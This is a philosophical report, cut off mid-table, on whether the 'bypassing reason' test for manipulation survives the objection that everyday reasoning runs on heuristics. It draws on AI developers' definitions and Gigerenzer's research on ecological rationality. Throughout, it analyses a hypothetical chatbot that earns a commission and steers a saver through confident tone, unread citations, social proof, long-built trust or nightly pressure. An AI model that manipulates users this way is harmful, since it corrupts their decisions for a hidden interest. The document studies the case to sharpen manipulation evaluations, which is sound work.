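# The objection that ordinary human reasoning is itself heuristic

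## The bypassing test for manipulation and the objection to it

Manipulation is a form of influence that falls somewhere between honest argument and force. A doctor who explains why a drug will help is persuading her patient, and a robber with a gun is coercing his victim. A man who sulks until his friends give way, or plays on their guilt, is doing neither, and this is usually called manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes such tactics a single kind of thing. The disagreement matters in medical ethics and in debates about advertising. It now matters to AI developers too, because some of them test whether their systems manipulate users, and they need a definition to count cases.

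According to the bypassing test, a popular account of manipulation, an influence is manipulative if it works by bypassing the target's capacity to reason. One ground for the test is a contrast with rational persuasion, which offers the target evidence and reasons to weigh. If rational persuasion is a respectable way to change someone's mind because it engages their reason, then the disreputable way is presumably to bypass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a second ground, that the idea fits the clearest cases. Actual subliminal advertising almost certainly has little power, but if a subliminal message could send cinema audiences out to buy a cola, most people would call it manipulation, and the explanation that comes to mind is that it bypassed the viewers' reason.

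### Heuristics, cues and fast thinking

The objection to the test starts from the observation that people reason much of the time with heuristics. A heuristic, or shortcut, is a rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. A traveller in a strange town uses one when she picks the fuller of two restaurants without considering the menus, prices or reviews. The crowd is her cue, meaning an observable feature from which a person infers something she cannot check directly. A confident tone of voice, a brand name or a footnote can also be a cue.

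Psychologists also distinguish fast thinking from slow thinking. On the account that Daniel Kahneman made famous, fast thinking is automatic and unconscious and responds to only a narrow range of information, while slow thinking is effortful and conscious and can overrule fast thinking. This distinction does not match the one between heuristics and reason, because slow thinking can also use heuristics. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, describe heuristics as processes that may be "conscious or unconscious". A man who says to himself "I know nothing about boilers, so I'll go with whatever the plumber recommends" is thinking slowly and applying a heuristic.

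### The test in use

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, builds the bypassing test into its definition of manipulation, which is "influencing the target's decision-making by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". The paper adds that an influencer can do this by "exploiting cognitive heuristics or biases", or by misrepresenting information. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which it says succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's own scrutiny. The team has since applied the same methods to some 10,000 participants, and they underlie the manipulation results that Google published with its Gemini 3 model, so the wording of the definition already matters in practice.

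That definition differs from the one in the company's public announcement. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes harmful manipulation as "exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into making harmful choices". King's version makes a bad choice part of the meaning, while Akbulut and colleagues treat the damage to the person's deliberation as a harm in itself, however the choice turns out. A chatbot that tricks someone into an excellent pension plan therefore manipulates her on the researchers' definition but not on King's. The researchers also use "manipulative cues" to mean the influencer's tactics, such as appealing to guilt or inventing a deadline. In this report, a cue is something the target relies on to make a judgment.

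Other developers and researchers use much the same idea. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes manipulation as influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", and tells Claude never to persuade by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in chatbot text, describes manipulators as using emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to "bypass deliberative scrutiny". *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) codes the requests that one AI agent makes of another, and applies the label "manipulation" only to those that exploit mental shortcuts and biases to undermine the other agent's ability to decide for itself.

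The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines manipulation as influencing someone, in pursuit of a goal, without their full awareness or understanding. It also warns that the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion is contentious in practice, because researchers disagree about how to identify the harmful cases.

### A saver and two funds

Suppose a saver asks a chatbot which of two funds to buy. In fluent, confident prose, it names one, cites two sources and adds that most savers choose the same fund. She buys it without opening either source, comparing the charges or looking up what other savers do.

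The story is plausible. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports interviews about confidence indicators in chatbots, in which people described using stated confidence to decide when to rely on an answer and when to check it. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already done the checking for them. The saver's total lack of checking is less typical, at least by people's own account. In a survey of chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), only 8.5% said that they rarely verify what they get, and 68% said that they always verify factual content, though people may well overstate their diligence. The same researchers asked what would raise users' confidence without any need to double-check. The most common request among the 77 who answered was for sources, which act as cues when they make checking feel unnecessary.

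The chatbot influenced what the saver did through her mental shortcuts: she treated fluency and confidence as signs of competence, citations as signs of research, and popularity as a sign of quality. On a quick reading of the DeepMind definition, that looks like manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, includes a rule for spotting "authority faking", which applies when an AI, instead of persuading through logic, borrows outside endorsement to make its position harder to challenge. Two citations that the saver will never read might fit that rule, but so might the footnotes in a good encyclopedia.

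### The objection in four steps

That last comparison is the objection in miniature. If influence through shortcuts is manipulation, then almost everyone who has ever given sound advice to a busy person is a manipulator. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. People rely on cues such as confidence, citations and other people's choices nearly all the time.
2. That reliance is often rational.
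3. So working through cues cannot be what makes an influence bypass reason.
4. So, to separate manipulative uses of cues from innocent ones, the bypassing test needs a further criterion, and the test does not supply one.

A defender of the test could dispute step 1 by pointing out that the survey respondents say they check things, and arguing that they surely check harder when money is at stake. But checking often means replacing one cue with another. If the saver had opened the two sources, she would have had to decide whether to believe them, probably by the publisher's name or the look of the site. She can work some things out for herself, such as what a 1% annual charge costs over twenty years, but few people could audit a fund.

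The argument needs step 2 to hold often, but not always. Two bodies of work support the step, and Klenk (2024) draws on both in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* to argue that the bypassing test produces false positives.

Ecological rationality is the view that a heuristic is rational to the extent that it fits the environment in which it is used. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, hold that simple heuristics are neither rational nor irrational in themselves. Klenk's example is the recognition heuristic: someone who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. The guess is sensible wherever famous cities tend to be large, and it takes no deliberation. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* goes further and claims that rationality requires people to use heuristics in many circumstances, though not all. For the saver, this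 view makes it important whether confident, well-sourced chatbot answers about funds tend to be right.

The other is the epistemology of testimony, the branch of philosophy that deals with when a person may believe something because somebody told her. Klenk observes that people often accept testimony without consciously weighing it once they have judged the source credible. Yet hardly anyone would say that a stranger who gives someone directions to the station has manipulated that person.

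Either line of support can be present without the other. A traveller who follows the crowd into a restaurant relies on a cue, though nobody has told her anything. A neighbour's report that the road is closed may deserve belief even if the listener has no idea how often that neighbour is right about roads.

A defender can most easily challenge the move from step 2 to step 3, which assumes that a rational way of handling information is an exercise of reason, however quick or unconscious. An essayist in The Philosophers' Magazine argues for this assumption, holding that reasoning is roughly the capacity to respond to information appropriately, and that fast processes have it as much as slow ones do. The essay's evidence includes expert handball players, who pick worse options when they have time to think than when they must respond at once.

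One can reject the assumption by using "reason" to mean only conscious deliberation, which is one of several rival readings of "bypassing". Then step 3 fails, and the saver's reason was bypassed. But so was the reason of the person who took directions to the station, and the test would count as manipulation something too common and harmless to be what anyone meant by the word. Klenk adopts this reading for simplicity, and as a result testimony and the recognition heuristic are false positives.

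### Empty or underdetermined

Two conclusions can be drawn at step 4, and they are easy to confuse. The strong conclusion is that the test is empty because all thinking runs on cues, so "bypasses reason" applies to everything or to nothing, and researchers should drop the phrase. The weak conclusion is that the test is underdetermined. On this view, the idea that manipulation is hostile to reason may well be partly right, but the test cannot settle cases that depend on cues until somebody adds a criterion.

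The strong conclusion does not follow from the argument. Step 2 leaves room for plenty of irrational reliance on cues, and the cola message still counts as bypassing on any reading, since it doesn't engage the viewers' reasoning at all. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, if hypnosis and subliminal messages set the standard for bypassing, guilt trips and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on yours) don't meet it. A test that caught only such extreme cases would not be empty, but it would be of little use to anyone reading chatbot transcripts.

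The weak conclusion does follow, as the saver's case shows. Suppose that the chatbot's confidence rises and falls with the strength of its evidence, that both sources are sound, and that most savers do choose that fund. Now suppose instead that the company behind the chatbot earns a commission on the fund, and that the answer would have sounded just as confident and cited just as many sources whatever the fund was like. The chatbot's words and the saver's reasoning can be identical in both cases. So if only the second chatbot manipulates her, the difference can't be whether she used a shortcut. The word "exploiting" in the DeepMind definition is presumably meant to capture the difference. But a coder who reads "exploiting" as "using" will mark both conversations as manipulation, while a coder who reads it as "abusing" will want to know why the chatbot produced those citations, which a transcript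 may not show. Klenk makes a similar point with the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

Some writers have already added a criterion to the bypassing test without presenting it as one. Anthropic's constitution counts appeals to emotion among Claude's legitimate means as long as they are accurate and relevant. Those are good requirements, but they don't follow from the idea of bypassing. The essayist in The Philosophers' Magazine adds a different criterion, that influence is disrespectful when it gives a mental process the kind of input it handles badly. That can happen with arguments as easily as with shortcuts.

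A separate complaint is that the test also misses some cases of manipulation. Klenk notes that charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without seeming to bypass anyone's reason, and a better account of cues would not obviously help the test identify these.

Judging the saver's chatbot therefore means answering several questions, roughly in this order. What would it mean for the advice to have bypassed her reason? Are confidence, citations and popularity reliable guides to a good fund when they come from a chatbot? Was the chatbot, or someone behind it, exploiting her reliance on them? Could she reasonably take its word, if a chatbot can give its word at all, without weighing the reasons herself? What if it had given no advice and only listed one fund first, which would be a nudge (a change in presentation that steers a choice without removing options)? And what should a researcher who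 reads the conversation afterwards record?

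## Choosing a meaning for bypassing reason

Whether the chatbot's advice bypassed the saver's reason depends on what "bypass" means, and philosophers have given the word at least four meanings, from strict to loose. The saver's case helps test them because the honest chatbot and the commission chatbot give her the same words. The honest chatbot's confidence follows its evidence, while the commission chatbot would have sounded just as sure about any fund. A useful meaning ought to distinguish the two for a reason that also applies to other cases.

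### No deliberation at all

On the strictest reading, an influence bypasses reason only if it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation. The examples tend to be science fiction. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, takes one from Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder. In a less exotic version, reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Cave distinguishes conscious motives from unconscious ones and calls influence on the unconscious ones "motive manipulation". He doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way.

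Neither chatbot does this. The saver knows that she wants a good return, and she takes the answer as a reason to buy. If the fluent prose affected her without her noticing, it affected her judgement of the funds, not a motive hidden from her. The objection about heuristics therefore can't undermine the strict reading, since following a cue is not the same as skipping deliberation. But the strict reading avoids the objection only because it covers so little. It leaves out guilt trips, gaslighting, charm, nagging and threats to sulk.

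### Hidden influence

On a milder reading, an influence bypasses reason if it escapes the target's conscious reasoning, most obviously by going unnoticed. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version in 1981. Noggle (2021) lists Ware's conditions in *Manipulation in Politics*. The distinctive one is that the target either does not know or does not understand how the influencer is affecting her choices. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote more bluntly in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence". They add that the target could not easily have become aware of it.

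The saver can see the words, but their effect on her may be hidden, since she probably has no idea how much the fluent style raised her confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it in favour of this view that it covers framing effects, cognitive biases and other fast processes that people cannot observe in themselves. That breadth is a problem for anyone worried about heuristics, because fast processes are just as hard to observe when they work well. A woman who recognises her brother's voice on the phone, for example, couldn't say how she did it. If a hidden effect is enough, the honest chatbot manipulates the saver too.

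The purpose behind the answer is a better candidate, because only the commission chatbot has a reason to hide its purpose. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield argues that their methods make their intentions deniable. Either view gives the verdict about the saver that most people would want. But much manipulation is open. A teenager who nags for a new phone wants a new phone, and everybody in the house knows it. Similarly, Noggle points out that "social proof", the tactic of telling people what everyone else is doing, can be manipulative without any deception, as in a cult. The saver's chatbot used this tactic when it said that most savers choose this fund.

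Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects more open cases. In one of them Zaire, who works in online marketing, knows why adverts for baby products follow her as she nears thirty. She tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. A defender could answer that Zaire sees the adverts' purpose without seeing how they work on her feelings. Klenk has a further argument that doesn't rest on intuitions about cases. Susser and his colleagues hold that manipulation has occurred only if the influence stayed hidden. So a salesman's scheme stops counting as manipulation once the target sees through it, even though the salesman did the same thing either way. Blame then starts to shift towards people who ought to have noticed, and the obvious remedy becomes teaching the public to be more alert instead of restraining the salesman.

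One line of small print about the commission might clear the company, because the saver could then easily have found out about it. But she would still be relying on the same tone and unread footnotes.

### Non-rational input, and the trilemma

Perhaps an influence can bypass a person's reason even when that person is reasoning and is aware of the influence. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". One can build a third reading on this, in which the target does deliberate, but the influencer introduces something non-rational into the deliberation.

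The objection is strongest here. A confident tone is not evidence about a fund's charges. If that makes the tone a non-rational input, both chatbots manipulate the saver, and so does a doctor who speaks firmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other awkward cases: graphic films about texting while driving that tell drivers nothing new, appeals to imagine oneself in another person's place, and dressing up for a date. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds smiling at a clerk. Cohen also notes that "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a taunt depending on tone and manner, which nobody assesses as reasons. If such things bypass reason, Cohen observes, then all language is manipulation.

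A defender may want to widen "reason" to include fitting emotions. On this view, the film is acceptable because fear of texting at the wheel is reasonable. But someone then has to decide which appeals to emotion are fitting.

The result is a trilemma, which the encyclopedia entry describes in its March 2026 revision. If "bypassing" is taken literally, clear cases of manipulation such as guilt trips are excluded. If it covers any non-rational influence, dressing smartly counts as manipulation. If "reason" is then widened to exclude such harmless cases, we still have to determine which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to the question that "bypassing" was supposed to answer. The entry leaves open the possibility of a solution.

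The entry makes the last point about emotions, but it also applies to cues. Someone who says that trusting a well-sourced answer is a use of reason must say which sources deserve trust, and when. So the objection from heuristics is a special case of an older difficulty, and a definition that resolves that difficulty for cues may not resolve it for guilt or fear.

### Gorin's case against "bypass or subvert"

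Many philosophers broaden the test to say that manipulation either bypasses reason or subverts it, where subverting means that the target's reason is at work but goes wrong. Gorin regards this as the dominant view in the literature and thinks it is false on every reading of "subvert". He works from four rational capacities: revising one's beliefs logically, weighing options against one's own beliefs and values, adjusting to new information, and acting on one's own judgement.

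Manipulation doesn't always bypass reason. For example, Jones, a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists, quotes Scripture to win religious voters. He is manipulating them, but his plan relies on their reasoning, since they must infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

Whether Jones subverted their reasoning depends on what subversion is, and Gorin tries three answers. On one, the manipulator interferes directly, by stirring up a mental state that stops the target thinking properly. I interfere in this way if I have grudgingly agreed to go to a play with you and then set off your compulsion to check the stove, so that we turn back and miss it. But some manipulators only use a weakness that is already there. Gorin's doctor does not want to give a scarce treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who is set on having it. He tells her that 10 percent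 of patients don't survive it instead of saying, just as truthfully, that 90 percent do, and she refuses it.

To include the doctor, one can say that a manipulator subverts reason by keeping it from doing its job, which is to help people achieve their own ends. Gorin offers a counterexample. Jacques believes that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them and kills himself. His reason did its job, given what he believed and valued, so James would not count as a manipulator under this definition.

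Perhaps, then, its job is larger: to lead people to do what there is in fact good reason to do, whatever they happen to believe. Jacques arguably had no good reason to die, so James subverted his reason after all. Gorin replies with two cases in which the target gets nothing but good reasons:

- Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time. To win your trust he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims that you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country, and he never tells the lie.
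- Green runs for president only in order to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which most of her voters don't want. She adopts popular policies on everything else because they are popular, argues for them well, wins, and gets to work on emissions. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones.

In both cases, Gorin says, somebody manipulates people into doing what they have good reason to do, and they do it for those reasons. Claudia Mills had written that a manipulator treats reasons as causal levers, and that a bad reason may work as well as a good one. Gorin adds that a good reason may work as well as a bad one. Sound arguments can therefore be a means of manipulation.

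Chatbot users should worry about the case in which the lie is never told. A company could have its chatbot give the saver a year of excellent advice on budgeting and mortgages so that she trusts it when it recommends the company's fund. She would have been right to follow all the advice she received before that recommendation.

I think the best reply for a defender of the "bypass or subvert" view is that in these cases the target has to judge both the arguments and the person offering them, and Gorin considers only the arguments. The would-be liar hides the fact that bears most on whether to trust him, so he subverts your reasoning about him even while he improves your reasoning about everything else. Gorin's answer is that you had no reason to withhold your trust, since the lie never comes. That seems hasty, because a plan to deceive you is a reason for caution for as long as the plan stands.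 If you learned that a lodger had meant to burgle you until he was offered a job abroad, you would not conclude that you'd been right to give him a key. The view is easier to defend in the case of Green's voters. They oppose her emissions policies, and she hides how much those policies matter to her, so they cannot weigh the candidates against their own preferences, which is one of the capacities on Gorin's list.

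Cohen agrees with Gorin about Jacques but gives the defender some further help. In one example, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully tells her that she will make useful contacts there. He privately hopes she will bring a friend he fancies. Cohen does not think this is manipulation, but he thinks it would be if David had sought Dina out to tell her the same thing, knowing that she was attracted to him. A hidden motive is therefore not enough for manipulation. The defender can say that the motive must also matter to how the target should take the advice, as a commission plainly does.

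The reply relies on concealment to explain what makes influence manipulative, so it inherits the problem of the nagging teenager. It also helps little with Jacques, because his cousin's greed doesn't weaken the argument against God's existence. In that case, the defender has to say that James does something wicked by honest means, and that "manipulation" is the wrong word for it. Some readers will easily accept that.

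### Responding worse to reasons

Several recent accounts of manipulation replace the idea of bypassing reason with the question of whether the influence damages how a person responds to reasons. Jason Hanna describes manipulation, or at least some of it, as the intentional use of non-rational means that affect deliberation "for the worse". In later work (2018), Gorin calls it influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that this can happen without bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that the manipulator exploits the target's ability to act on reasons so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason.

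These accounts sound alike, but they give different results for the commission chatbot. Suppose the fund happens to be the better one. On Hanna's account, it is hard to say what got worse, since the saver chose the fund that careful research would have led her to. Renzo's account requires the company to want her to fall short, but it only wants her to buy the fund. Perhaps it intends her to rely on a confidence that means nothing, and perhaps that is a wrong reason, but one has to argue for it. Gorin's wording gives the clearest result. The commission chatbot would have given the same answer if the fund had been bad, so its answer doesn't track reasons, whereas the honest chatbot's does.

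This reading withstands the objection better than the others, because a shortcut isn't necessarily a poor response to reasons. But it is incomplete without a definition of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are many notions of reason, including objective, subjective and ecological ones, and that nobody can evaluate these accounts without knowing which one they use. The saver's reliance on two unopened sources, for example, looks careless if the standard is what a full comparison of the funds would support, but it may have been the best thing she could do with an evening to spare and no training in finance.

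A definition must also specify which part of an influence has to track reasons. Cohen examines a fuller definition of Gorin's, under which exploiting means of influence that "do not reliably track reasons" is enough for manipulation. Cohen objects that this would count a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder as manipulation. It might also count the honest chatbot as manipulative because of its prose style. The chatbot's stated confidence follows the evidence, but it presumably writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

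All three definitions also include intention. The company behind the commission chatbot can have intentions, but it is less clear that a chatbot can. An algorithm that tries out different messages and keeps those that sell may settle on tactics that nobody chose. Some philosophers therefore say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and others attribute the manipulation to careless designers. Klenk makes carelessness part of the definition. On his account, a manipulator aims at some effect on the target without caring whether the chosen method reveals to her any reasons she may have to go along. The fund company fits that description without wishing anyone ill. So do parents who bribe a toddler into putting on a coat, and Klenk accepts this because he does not use "manipulation" as a criticism. Anyone who does will need a further standard for when the carelessness is wrong.

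### Trickery, and what counts as faulty

On the trickery account, to manipulate someone is to trick her into a faulty mental state. In Mills's version, the manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle extended the idea to beliefs, desires and emotions, each of which can fall short of its own norms. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters less to the choice. Anne Barnhill's version is similar, but she adds that falling short is typically or probably against the target's interests.

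According to Cohen, Noggle judges a non-rational influence by whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the target's position as a decision-maker. This test handles several counterexamples to the looser reading of "bypassing". The film about texting at the wheel, for example, passes because it is meant to make a driver's fear match the danger.

It also partly handles the saver's case. After reading the answer, she believes that this is the better fund and that the chatbot's confidence shows it has researched the question carefully. In the commission case, the second belief is false even if the first is true. But we know this only because the story stipulates that one chatbot's confidence follows the evidence and the other's doesn't. We could not have worked out that difference from the idea of a faulty state.

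Philosophers also disagree about whose standard of fault applies. Mills, and Noggle in 1996, used the influencer's own standard, by which a manipulator tries to induce what he himself regards as a fault. Hanna prefers an objective standard, and Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent. The company has no view on whether the fund is good, so it may not count as manipulative by the influencer's standard.

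The trickery account escapes the crude form of the objection from heuristics, in which every use of a shortcut counts as manipulation. It still needs a standard for what counts as faulty, and Cohen shows how hard that is to set with an example from the debate about nudges. Noggle says that customers who take the salad because it is at eye level are paying attention to something irrelevant. Cohen answers that attending first to what is in plain sight is an indispensable strategy for any creature with limited time and attention. If "faulty" means short of the ideal, nearly all human thinking is faulty, and the saver is misled in both versions of her story. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, object that many philosophical accounts ignore how far real people fall short of the rational ideal. If "faulty" means below what one can reasonably expect of a busy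 person, the account must specify how reliable a cue has to be before relying on it is reasonable.

That is still progress, because one can try to measure whether a chatbot is right about funds more often when it is more confident, but can hardly measure whether it "bypassed reason".

Cohen also denies that manipulation needs any faulty state. Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D, which Gabby likes no better and no worse than A. Daphne argues for B, then, once Gabby has settled on B, for C, and finally for D. Each step is reasonable, and Gabby is content with D, yet Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her. Chatbots that talk to the same person for weeks have many opportunities to do this. But the case is less clear than Cohen suggests, because Gabby would presumably resent the secret plan, and the defender of the "bypass or subvert" view already counts secret plans as a way of bypassing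 or subverting reason.

### Pressure

Some manipulation has little to do with shortcuts. A parent who buys a phone to stop the nagging infers nothing from a cue. He weighs the price of the phone against another month of nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. They treated such cases as a middle ground between persuasion and coercion. Guilt trips can belong here or under trickery. Guilt that is out of proportion is a faulty state, as in trickery, but in an example of Barnhill's, a father sincerely thinks that his daughter ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents with a trip to New York, and tells her so until she cancels.

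Noggle has since tried to explain pressure in the same way as trickery. On his 2025 account, people who give in to pressure also make a mistake, because they act against their own better judgement. That fits someone worn down into taking a loan she knows is foolish, but it fits the parent less well, since buying the phone may really be worth it for peace at home.

The chatbot could also pressure the saver, by asking every evening whether she has moved her money or by writing that it will be disappointed if she doesn't. She might give in without believing anything new about the fund. Even a perfect account of which cues deserve trust would not explain what is wrong with that, so anyone judging a conversation has to consider pressure separately.

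Gorin's later formulation is the most useful starting point for advice like the saver's, which influences her through her beliefs about the funds. It distinguishes the two chatbots even when the commission chatbot happens to recommend the better fund. The trickery account is nearly as useful here, and more useful for influence through emotions.

| Reading or account | What the objection from heuristics does to it | Further criterion it needs |
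|---|---|---|
| No deliberation at all | Leaves it standing, but it misses nearly all everyday manipulation, including the commission chatbot | Some way to include cases in which the target does deliberate |
| Hidden influence | Hits it if a hidden effect is enough, since sound shortcuts are also hard to observe in oneself | Which facts the influencer must not hide, and a separate rule for open manipulation |
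| Non-rational input | Hits it hardest: a firm tone or a smart suit would count | Which cues and feelings are fit to influence a decision |
| Responding worse to reasons | Mostly leaves it standing, since using a shortcut can be a good response to reasons | Which notion of reason applies, and whether the cue would have been there had the facts been different |
| Trickery | Moves the problem to the word "faulty" | How reliable a cue must be before relying on it is reasonable, and by whose standard |
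| Pressure | Does not apply, since giving in need not involve a shortcut | When a cost imposed on refusing is unfair |

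## Checking that a shortcut is reliable where it is used

The trickery account needs a standard for how reliable a cue is. Psychologists have a measure of reliability and several decades of results, which are also relevant to the objection's claim that relying on shortcuts is often rational.

The measure goes back to Egon Brunswik, who argued in the mid-twentieth century that psychologists should study people's surroundings as carefully as they study people, because the surroundings determine how good a person's cues are. He called the goodness of a cue its ecological validity.

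In classical theories of rational choice, people list every possible outcome, attach a probability and a value to each, and pick the option that is best on average. Herbert Simon thought that real people could not do this and instead set a standard and take the first option that meets it. For example, someone might view flats until one is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. He also suggested that simple methods can work because the environment has regularities, and he compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

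In the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer and his research group built a programme on that idea. They specify a heuristic precisely enough for a computer to follow, run it on real data, and look for the features of the data that make it succeed or fail. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recalls that he introduced the term "ecological rationality" because others had taken over Simon's term, "bounded rationality". Economists were using it to mean finding the best option within limits, and psychologists who studied biases were using it to mean irrationality.

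### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A cue's validity is the share of its verdicts that are right. Suppose the saver's chatbot compared 50 pairs of funds. In 20 pairs it described both funds with equal confidence, so the confidence cue gave no verdict. In the other 30, the fund it described more confidently later did better in 24 cases and worse in 6. The cue's validity is 24 / (24 + 6) = 0.8.

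The 20 pairs without a verdict don't count towards validity, so a highly valid cue may seldom help. A cue with a validity of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and one well below 0.5 is useful if you choose the opposite of what it indicates. Thirty verdicts are also a small sample, so by standard statistical methods, 24 right out of 30 is compatible with a true validity from about 0.63 to 0.9.

The number applies only to the set of cases it came from. Among German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, having been an exposition site has a validity of 0.91 for guessing which of two cities is larger. It is presumably useless for guessing which gets more rain. Likewise, the 0.8 would apply only to this chatbot on these funds over these years, and someone would have to count again for mortgages.

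### Deciding on one good reason

The best-known heuristic in Gigerenzer's programme is take-the-best. It applies when someone has to judge which of two things scores higher on something she can't look up. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, break it into three rules:

1. Search through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that discriminates, meaning that one of the two things has the feature and the other lacks it.
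3. Decide that the one with the feature scores higher.

If two German cities have both been exposition sites, the best cue doesn't separate them, so a person using the shortcut moves on to the next cue, which is having a football team in the top division (validity 0.87). If only one city has such a team, they pick that city and stop, even if every remaining cue favours the other. If no cue separates the cities, they guess.

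This looks careless next to multiple regression, the standard statistical method, which gives every cue a weight and adds them all up. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the two methods in twenty environments, which were data sets from psychology, sociology, biology and economics. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, from cues such as writing scores. Ten of the data sets came from a textbook on regression, which is hardly a source with a grudge against it. Each method learned its weights or its order of cues from one half of the data, and then had to choose between pairs in the other half. The researchers also tested tallying, which counts the cues on each side without weighting them, and a version of take-the-best that searches the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics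 that make us smart*, give the averages:

| Method | Cues used per choice | Correct on data already seen | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| One cue, random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the data it was fitted to but lost nine points on new data, while take-the-best lost four. Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to predict the outcome. The audiences expected take-the-best to score five to ten points below regression, and nobody guessed that it would come out ahead.

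The margin is only three points, though, and it is an average, so regression may well have scored higher in some of the twenty environments. The bottom row matters more for the saver, because it shows that searching the cues in a good order scores six points higher than searching them at random. Take-the-best learned its order from half the data. A saver who has never recorded which cues gave the right answer about funds has no order learned in this way. She may have picked up a good one from experience or from other people, but that has to be shown.

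### Bias and variance

Why would a method do better by ignoring information? Gigerenzer and Brighton answer with a standard result from statistics, which splits the error a method makes on new cases into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the part of the error that nobody could predict. If a method learned from many different samples of the same size, its bias would be the distance between its average answer and the truth, and its variance would be how much its answers changed from one sample to the next. "Bias" here has nothing to do with prejudice. A rigid method tends to have high bias and low variance, because it can't adjust much to either the true pattern or the accidents of a particular sample. A flexible method tends to have low bias and high variance.

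Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to London's daily temperatures for the year 2000, using samples of 30 days. Curves with more bends fitted the sample better, but the error in predicting the other days fell at first and then rose, because the more flexible curves were fitting random variation in those 30 days. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. Although a degree-10 curve can match it exactly and a degree-2 curve cannot, the degree-2 curve made better predictions when both were fitted to 30 noisy observations.

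Take-the-best gains in the same way, by ignoring how far cues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a greedier version that re-ranks the remaining cues at every step to account for their overlap with the cues already used. The greedy version fits known data better but predicts city sizes worse. To see whether this always happens, they also built two artificial environments. Take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version in one and worse in the other, even though its bias was zero in the one where it did worse. They describe a heuristic as a bet on what the environment is like.

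### The recognition heuristic

The recognition heuristic is simpler still. Someone who has heard of only one of two cities guesses that it is the larger. In their 2002 paper *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer report asking about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. Around two thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego. All the Germans did, and about half of them had never heard of San Antonio. The sample is too small to be more than an anecdote, but it shows how the rule works. Newspapers mention large cities more often, so people are more likely to have heard of them, and not having heard of a city is a sign that it is small.

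Goldstein and Gigerenzer worked out how well someone will do on a test made up of all the pairs from a set of N things if she recognises n of them. Some pairs contain one thing she recognises, and there she follows the heuristic and is right with probability α, the recognition validity. In pairs where she recognises neither, she guesses. In pairs where she recognises both, she uses whatever else she knows and is right with probability β, the knowledge validity. Her expected share of right answers is

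f(n) = 2 (n/N) ((N − n)/(N − 1)) α + ((N − n)/N) ((N − n − 1)/(N − 1)) ½ + (n/N) ((n − 1)/(N − 1)) β

Their example has three sisters in Paris who must take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has never heard of any of them, so she guesses throughout and gets 50%. The eldest has heard of all 100, can never use the heuristic, and gets 60%, because β is 0.6. The middle sister has heard of half. For her, α is 0.8, and β is 0.6 as it is for the eldest. The 100 cities make 4,950 pairs:

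| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Chance of being right | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She recognises one city | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| She recognises neither | 1,225 | 0.5 | 612.5 |
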